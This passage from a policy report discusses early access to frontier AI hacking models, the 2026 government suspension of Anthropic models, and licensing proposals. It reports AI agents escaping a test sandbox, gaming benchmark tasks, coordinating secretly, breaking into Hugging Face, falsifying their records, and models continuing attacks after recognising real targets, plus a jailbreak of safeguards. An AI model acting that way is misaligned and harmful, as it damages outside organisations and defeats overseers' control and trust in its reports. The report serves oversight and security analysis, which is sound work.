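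Anthropic disputed that the finding was dangerous. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find all the flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's small, cheap Haiku 4.5.

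Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models.

The government did have some reason for its fear. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. An official who saw a small flaw in the safeguards three days after release could reasonably wonder what else attackers would find. That concern would have justified urgent testing, but it is a weak reason for withdrawing Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given vetted defenders that model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable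 5's safeguards made little difference to Mythos 5.

### What defenders lost

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse its decision. They wrote that the decision had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the suspension shortened the time defenders had to prepare before attackers could make full use of frontier AI. She also warned, in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), that banning foreign nationals could split security teams and slow patching, because technology companies employ engineers from all over the world.

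The suspension was less complete than the letter implies, because the directive named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. It was unclear how Anthropic decided which organisations kept it, so the company had a lot of discretion even during a government ban. ENISA, which was about to join, learned that it would get no access for the time being.

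Partners who kept Mythos Preview lost an upgrade they had used for three days at most. Security teams that relied on Fable 5 could return to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Switching made little difference to much of their work, since Fable 5's safeguards already passed risky security requests to Opus 4.8. The worst affected were probably organisations that had only just joined Glasswing, if they lost access altogether, and agencies such as the NSA, parts of which had begun to use Mythos 5.

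No partner appears to have published how many scans it abandoned or patches it delayed. The 19-day shutdown probably had little effect on open-source software. In late May Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. At its rate of about 12 reports a day, these would have lasted ten weeks, so it could have kept reporting throughout the shutdown without finding new flaws. A company scanning and fixing its own code would have lost more, because it had no such backlog.

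To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When Fable 5 returned after the shutdown, it was therefore somewhat less useful to developers who use it to find faults in their own programs.

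### Access returns, with conditions

Mythos 5 was the first model to come back. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release the model to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer.

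On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

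Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised to assign staff to work with government testers and to provide a large amount of computing power. Anthropic had been sharing models with CAISI for almost two years by then, so the offer partly continued existing work. But the company made it at the end of negotiations over a ban that the government could reimpose, so the agreement was voluntary only in a limited sense.

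OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for about 20 customers, whom it did not name. Accounts differ on how much say officials had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told the government about the customers' participation, whereas O'Brien reports that the administration had approved them.

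OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits because it thought they were the fastest route to a full release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, so the government's request delayed it by at least 12 days. During that time most defenders couldn't use a model that roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with a third of the output.

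### Do partner lists need approval?

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was taking over decisions about who could use the strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for their lists of partners, according to The Next Web's account of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. One of CNBC's sources said the White House would make these decisions through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that it had launched that week.

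A White House official denied this, saying, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," according to Quartz. That is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's role in June, when it decided which organisations could have Mythos 5 and when. The statement may still accurately describe the government's formal role under the executive order, which gives the clearinghouse no part in choosing a model's users.

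The companies' later actions suggest that the government's control was narrower than CNBC's sources expected. When Anthropic opened its three tiers to applicants in October, its published rules mentioned a joint review with the US government only for the top tier. Anthropic also aims to decide on lowest-tier applications in two days, which would be hard if officials had to approve every member. But these rules cover models already in use, so they don't show what happens when a company wants to share a new covered model for the first time. The framework that might explain this is still unpublished.

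### A quarrel over something else

A company can also lose the government's goodwill over matters unrelated to early access. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Trump told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months.

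The ban could have cut off the government's access to Mythos, but according to Axios, agencies tested the model anyway because it was too powerful to ignore. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that when one agency's contract dispute in effect becomes policy for the whole administration, other agencies look for exceptions. CISA and the Treasury had no part in the disagreement about weapons, but their access to a model that could protect civilian networks depended partly on it.

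It is unknown whether the dispute also influenced the June directive. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the directive raised this question and that allies of the administration denied that it had. The administration treated the matter as political to some extent. According to Axios, when Anthropic brought in a well-known security researcher to assess Amazon's findings, officials called the researcher a "radical Democrat".

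Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel version based on a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

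The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning matters for early access in general, which relies on developers keeping that ability so they can watch for misuse and cut off stolen accounts. A government that depends on such a model for its defences has to trust the supplier not to change it or switch it off in a dispute. If officials decide that risk is unacceptable, they will want copies they can run themselves, which would leave developers with much less control over what agencies do with their models.

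### A licence in all but name?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single one did. The government set secret standards for the models, helped choose their first users and decided when the public could have them. The left-leaning think tank doesn't claim that every restriction was wrong, and grants that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. Its main fear is abuse, because without published rules officials could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold back a company's model while its competitor released one.

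Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited preview, he called the system "de facto involuntary licensing". He complained that nobody knows how to qualify, and he thinks even the administration didn't know which safety standards would satisfy it.

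Others think voluntary cooperation, despite its faults, is better than licensing. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praises the June order for treating AI as a security matter "without pretending every model should need a federal permission slip". Under a licensing law, each new model would have to wait for official approval even if it added little risk, and Stout thinks most releases improve only gradually on earlier ones. He also argues that security depends on spreading useful abilities widely, which waiting for permits would slow.

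The voluntary system has also produced results, with companies taking part in CAISI's evaluations even though no law required them to. And when the government relented in June, it could let defenders have Mythos 5 and wait another five days before the public got Fable 5 back. A rigid statute might not have allowed separate dates.

But Stout was writing on 2 June, ten days before the government used export controls against Fable 5, and he warned that a review based on classified tests could "grow teeth later". He compared such a review to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for investigators that the US government promoted in the 1990s, and to the export controls on encryption from the same period. In his view, these showed how rules made for security can hold back innovation and protect established firms long before anyone admits it.

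"De facto" is almost too mild for Anthropic's case in June, because the government did require a licence, though for exports and not for releases as such. The phrase fits OpenAI's case better, because no known order prevented it from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's model off the market in an afternoon. The Brennan Center observes that developers can apparently ignore the government's concerns once the 30-day review ends, but that they know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they do.

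This arrangement gives defenders the disadvantages of a licence without the criteria, decision deadline and way to appeal that a licensing law would normally set out. In June, a hospital chain that had planned a month of scanning with Mythos 5 had no way to predict the suspension, challenge it or find out when it would end. Stout values the arrangement's flexibility, but the government has most of that flexibility.

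Aggressive government action could also harm cooperation in the long run. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer a model for testing if inaccurate results could lead to such action. So far, though, Anthropic has responded by promising the government more access. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute foresaw companies spending their time competing for political favour instead of building better tools for their customers.

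### From a favour to a duty

The EU's AI Act can already oblige a company to give access to a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the Act that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model if the company's documents don't show whether it complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. To do so, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or other technical means, and it can appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

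This is only a duty to allow inspection. It doesn't entitle ENISA to use Mythos to scan a European hospital's network, and ENISA still needed Anthropic's consent in September, five weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect. American controls could also prevent access. If the June directive had still applied, Anthropic would have needed a US government licence to let European officials use Fable 5, whatever the AI Act required.

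Proposals for US federal AI law became much stricter between June and September. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, included only a voluntary programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, although their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

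*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Status in early December 2026 | What it would add to the evaluations | Main limit |
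|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Fines for refusing the Commission access | Covers inspection, not use by defenders |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Bill | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | A slow regulator would delay releases |
| FRONTIER Act (revised by Trahan) | Bill | The least prescriptive of the three | No binding federal safety standards |
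| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect make the administration's current approach official. It would create an actual licence, which would settle the argument about de facto licensing. If it had applied in June, the dispute over Amazon's report might have taken place before Fable 5 went on sale, and customers would not have lost a model they had started to use. The effect on defenders would depend largely on whether "release" included sharing a model with selected partners. If it did, Glasswing's members would also have had to wait for approval. Otherwise, the law would not change who chooses early users.

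SAFE AI would improve the government's own access the most, because evaluators who already work inside a company don't have to wait for it to hand over a model. Under FRONTIER, companies would keep more freedom to set their own standards. All three mainly address what officials can examine and stop, so a bank or water company that a developer had turned down would gain little directly from any of them.

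Anthropic says it wants a law too. In its 12 June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. But a draft bill it circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, disappointed many safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

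The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, and requiring the government to disclose each use of that power. Companies could challenge a restriction in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. These conditions would have helped in June, when Anthropic had to negotiate over a directive without having seen the reasons for it in writing.

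The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a legal duty to undergo assessment would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If Congress required approval without paying for enough government testers, defenders could wait longer for a new model than they did in June.

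## Does early access help against dangers inside the company?

Early-access programmes and laws about releases both take effect when a model is about to leave the company. The attackers considered so far were outsiders who would get an equivalent model later than the defenders. But a developer's staff may use a model for weeks before any defender sees it, and during that time the strongest model in existence could harm people who have no comparable model.

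Dangers inside the company could arise in three ways. A model might act beyond the limits set for it while the company trains, tests or uses it. The company or one of its employees might deliberately misuse it. Or a thief might copy its weights, the files that make up a trained model.

### How long only the company has a model

Anthropic has published the clearest dates, for Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, Anthropic first held a 24-hour internal review, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff then got an early version on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the Glasswing announcement. Many launch partners had started using the model several weeks before that announcement, so Anthropic may have had it to itself for only two or three weeks. The public waited 105 days for a model of the same class.

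OpenAI has published less about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as Critical, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Daybreak members would get Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. OpenAI's accounts of the release don't give the date its staff began using the model.

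The third model in the table is one that OpenAI built purely for research.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February | Not given; a related model was running by 19 July | Training began in May or June |
| First outside testing | Not given | Before 3 September | None |
| First partner access | Several weeks before 7 April | 3 September | Never |
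| Public release | Never; Fable 5 followed on 9 June | Planned for the days after 3 September | Never |
| Time when only the company had it | Less than 42 days | Unknown | Its whole existence |

Only a few OpenAI staff ever used the research model. No early-access programme would have included it, because these programmes cover models that a company intends to share. It also did most of the damage in the best-documented case of AI agents attacking an outside company.

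### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the similarly sized research model with reduced safeguards to find the limits of their abilities. The models worked as agents, each on its own task for long periods, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

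Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found previously unknown flaws in the software around them, reached the internet and left messages for one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass.

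Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model.

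The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other data. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a group of research computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

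OpenAI had several chances to notice before Hugging Face did.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts it down |
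| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

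OpenAI recognised its own agents nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff first saw them. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour.

Hugging Face did not have a comparable model. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the company investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, which had trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in AISI's tests. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the attack.

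Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considered the breach the best evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Wider access might have made the investigation easier, but it would have given Hugging Face GPT-5.6 Sol at best, since OpenAI never planned to release the research model.

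Experts disagree about whether the agents went rogue, though the practical result for Hugging Face was the same either way. METR found that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said before that finding, a day after OpenAI's first announcement, that the agents had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). METR's finding makes his description too generous.

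### Anthropic finds three more

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected.

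Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the package registry removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

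The earliest break-in was in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the break-ins until late July. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is fair compared with the OpenAI incident, because Anthropic's models had been misled about where they were, but it is harder to excuse how Opus 4.7 behaved after it recognised the truth.

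Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. The AISI tests in which Mythos 5 targeted an open-source maintainer took place in the same month. Both OpenAI and Anthropic think the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. That is reassuring about the public products, but it also means the models were most dangerous in settings that customers and partners never see.

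### What an outside defender could do

Although a defender can't watch or stop an agent inside a developer's test environment, it can repair the systems the agent might reach, including those meant to contain it. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in software made by another company, JFrog. JFrog learned of the first flaw on 6 July, ten days after agents had begun exploiting it. If JFrog had searched that software with a strong model in the spring, it might have found some of the flaws first, and the agents might never have reached the internet. Early access helps in this way only if the defender has a strong enough model before the developer starts testing a stronger one.

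Deliberate misuse is harder to address from outside. An employee could have an unreleased model look for a way into a rival's network, or a company's leaders could order the same thing. This worry is based on what insiders could do, not on a documented case. A partner with the same model can look for the flaws an insider would use, but only once its own access begins, while the insider can start on the first day of internal use. The partner also can't see what the company's staff are doing. Anthropic can review what Mythos's outside users ask, but those users can't review Anthropic's own requests. OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that it monitors its internal use of models for signs of misbehaviour, but it runs that monitoring itself. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

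Early access helps most against theft, because a thief who has the weights is like any other outside attacker and can't use flaws that defenders have already fixed. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, highly capable state could have a "significant chance" of getting the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think that such states were making this a priority. Stolen weights would also provide the model's hacking ability.

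How much early access helps against a theft depends on when the theft happens. If a spy had copied Mythos Preview on 1 March, five days after staff first got it, the launch partners might not yet have started their scans. By 1 June, Mozilla had already fixed 271 bugs. If a thief had taken OpenAI's research model, no outsider would have used it beforehand to prepare.

### When the company controls the check

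Some people expect early access to act as a check on the developer, since outsiders who have a model can warn the public about it. The objection is that outsiders cannot properly check a company that controls their access.

Suppose a testing institute receives a model in September and finds nothing alarming. That result applies only to the version it received and the situations it tried. The company may have had a more dangerous research model in July, or an employee may have misused the same model in August, before the institute received it, and the institute would not know about either. The company decides what to share and when, and under a voluntary agreement it does not have to invite the institute again.

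METR's investigation is the best evidence of how this works in practice. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could study and agreed on seven questions with them, including one that OpenAI added. The dates left out the earlier incidents in training and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response was also out of scope. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

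This put pressure on METR, which depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR acknowledges that this worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Still, METR's figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages and files made the incident look worse than OpenAI's first announcement had. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment and reported that, apart from the cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. So access that a company controls can reveal a great deal when the company cooperates, but it can't show that there is nothing else to find, and it is least reliable when the company has something serious to hide.

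The investigators also started work late, on 29 July. That was 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and 78 days after an agent left the first message during training.

### Could defenders cope without more access?

Outside testers can spot a dangerous tendency before a company releases a model to millions of users. AISI did this with Astra, when its simulations showed that the model sometimes attacked outsiders. But a test shortly before release comes after the period of internal use, and the US government prefers to test nearly finished models, so its tests tend to fall near the end of that period. Testing can also endanger outsiders, as it did at AISI, and in Irregular's environment it led to real break-ins.

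A system that defenders have hardened with one model may also resist the next. Anthropic's three incidents support this, because the models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Any competent security review could have found those weaknesses, even without Mythos. But OpenAI's agents combined several unknown flaws, and Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach. Hardening with an older model therefore protects well against careless mistakes, but much less dependably against a large jump in ability.

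Defenders control the systems under attack, an advantage that doesn't depend on their model. They can read the logs, cancel stolen credentials and disconnect a server. Hugging Face stopped the agents while OpenAI, which had the stronger model, still didn't know they were loose. After the attack, McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the basics of security still decide the outcome. He works for Sophos, a security company, but the Hugging Face case supports him.

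It supports him only up to a point, because the agents had already reached dozens of servers. Hugging Face is also a technology company whose staff could run their own AI model to study the evidence. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had the same control over their systems, but at least two had noticed nothing. A clinic with no one reading its logs would probably miss a break-in too.

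Several companies also have models of similar strength, so a defender may be able to use one company's model against another's. In the ExploitGym results that Willison quotes, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, while most other models solved fewer than 15. In principle, a bank attacked by a model inside OpenAI could defend itself with Anthropic's best model, but it would need Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic may keep its strongest model to itself.

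Rival companies cannot see one another's internal tests either, and in 2026 they made similar mistakes at about the same time. They helped each other most through public disclosure, since Anthropic found its own break-ins only because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement.

### What would have to change

A company could give selected defenders and testers a model on the day its staff first use it. For Mythos Preview, that would have been 24 February, giving defenders a head start of 105 days instead of 63 before Fable 5's release. Under the simple mathematical model used earlier, the longer head start would have raised the share of serious open-source flaws closed before that release from 15% to about 28%. A thief or dishonest employee would also have had no time with the model before outsiders began preparing.

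The drawback is that outsiders would get the model when its developer understood it least. Anthropic admits that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. Each additional organisation with access also gives unauthorised users another way to reach the model. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts how a Discord group reached Mythos Preview partly through a contractor's access. Supporting outside users would take engineers away from research, and the developer might replace the version those users were testing within days.

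Even this rule would not have covered the research model unless it applied to models that a company never plans to release. It would also have to begin during training, when OpenAI's agents started leaving messages.

Placing testers inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes for government evaluators, would cover more of the danger. The testers would need to see records of training and internal use, choose their own questions and report to someone outside the company without needing its approval. They could then look for misuse by staff as well as misbehaviour by models. At OpenAI, a tester who saw the alert of 27 June would have had two weeks to object before the attack on Hugging Face began. They might not have objected, since OpenAI's own staff saw the alert and let the test continue.

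METR's work gives a rough idea of what a permanent team would cost. METR used about $400,000 of free computing in six days, mostly to have AI read transcripts that were too long for people to read. At that pace, 250 working days would cost about $17 million at one company and $83 million at five, not including salaries. A permanent team would probably spend less on most days, because it would not be reconstructing a crisis. But if the companies supplied the computing for free, as OpenAI did for METR, they would control another part of the check.

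Choosing an AI for this work is also difficult. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account. Some of the attacking agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records, although METR found only small, obvious examples. Using a rival's model would send one company's secrets to another. An open-weight model running on the company's premises would avoid both problems but would be weaker than the models it was checking.

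Inside testers could also leak secrets or grow too friendly with the people they were checking. If the testers worked for the government, officials would learn early about models that agencies such as the NSA want to use.

A cheaper measure would be to require developers to tell affected outsiders quickly and to provide a contact whom victims could ask whether the company's agents were responsible. This would not prevent an attack, and a company would still have to find the behaviour in its own records. But when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face's records already included the name of an OpenAI server. Such a contact at OpenAI might have recognised it days earlier.
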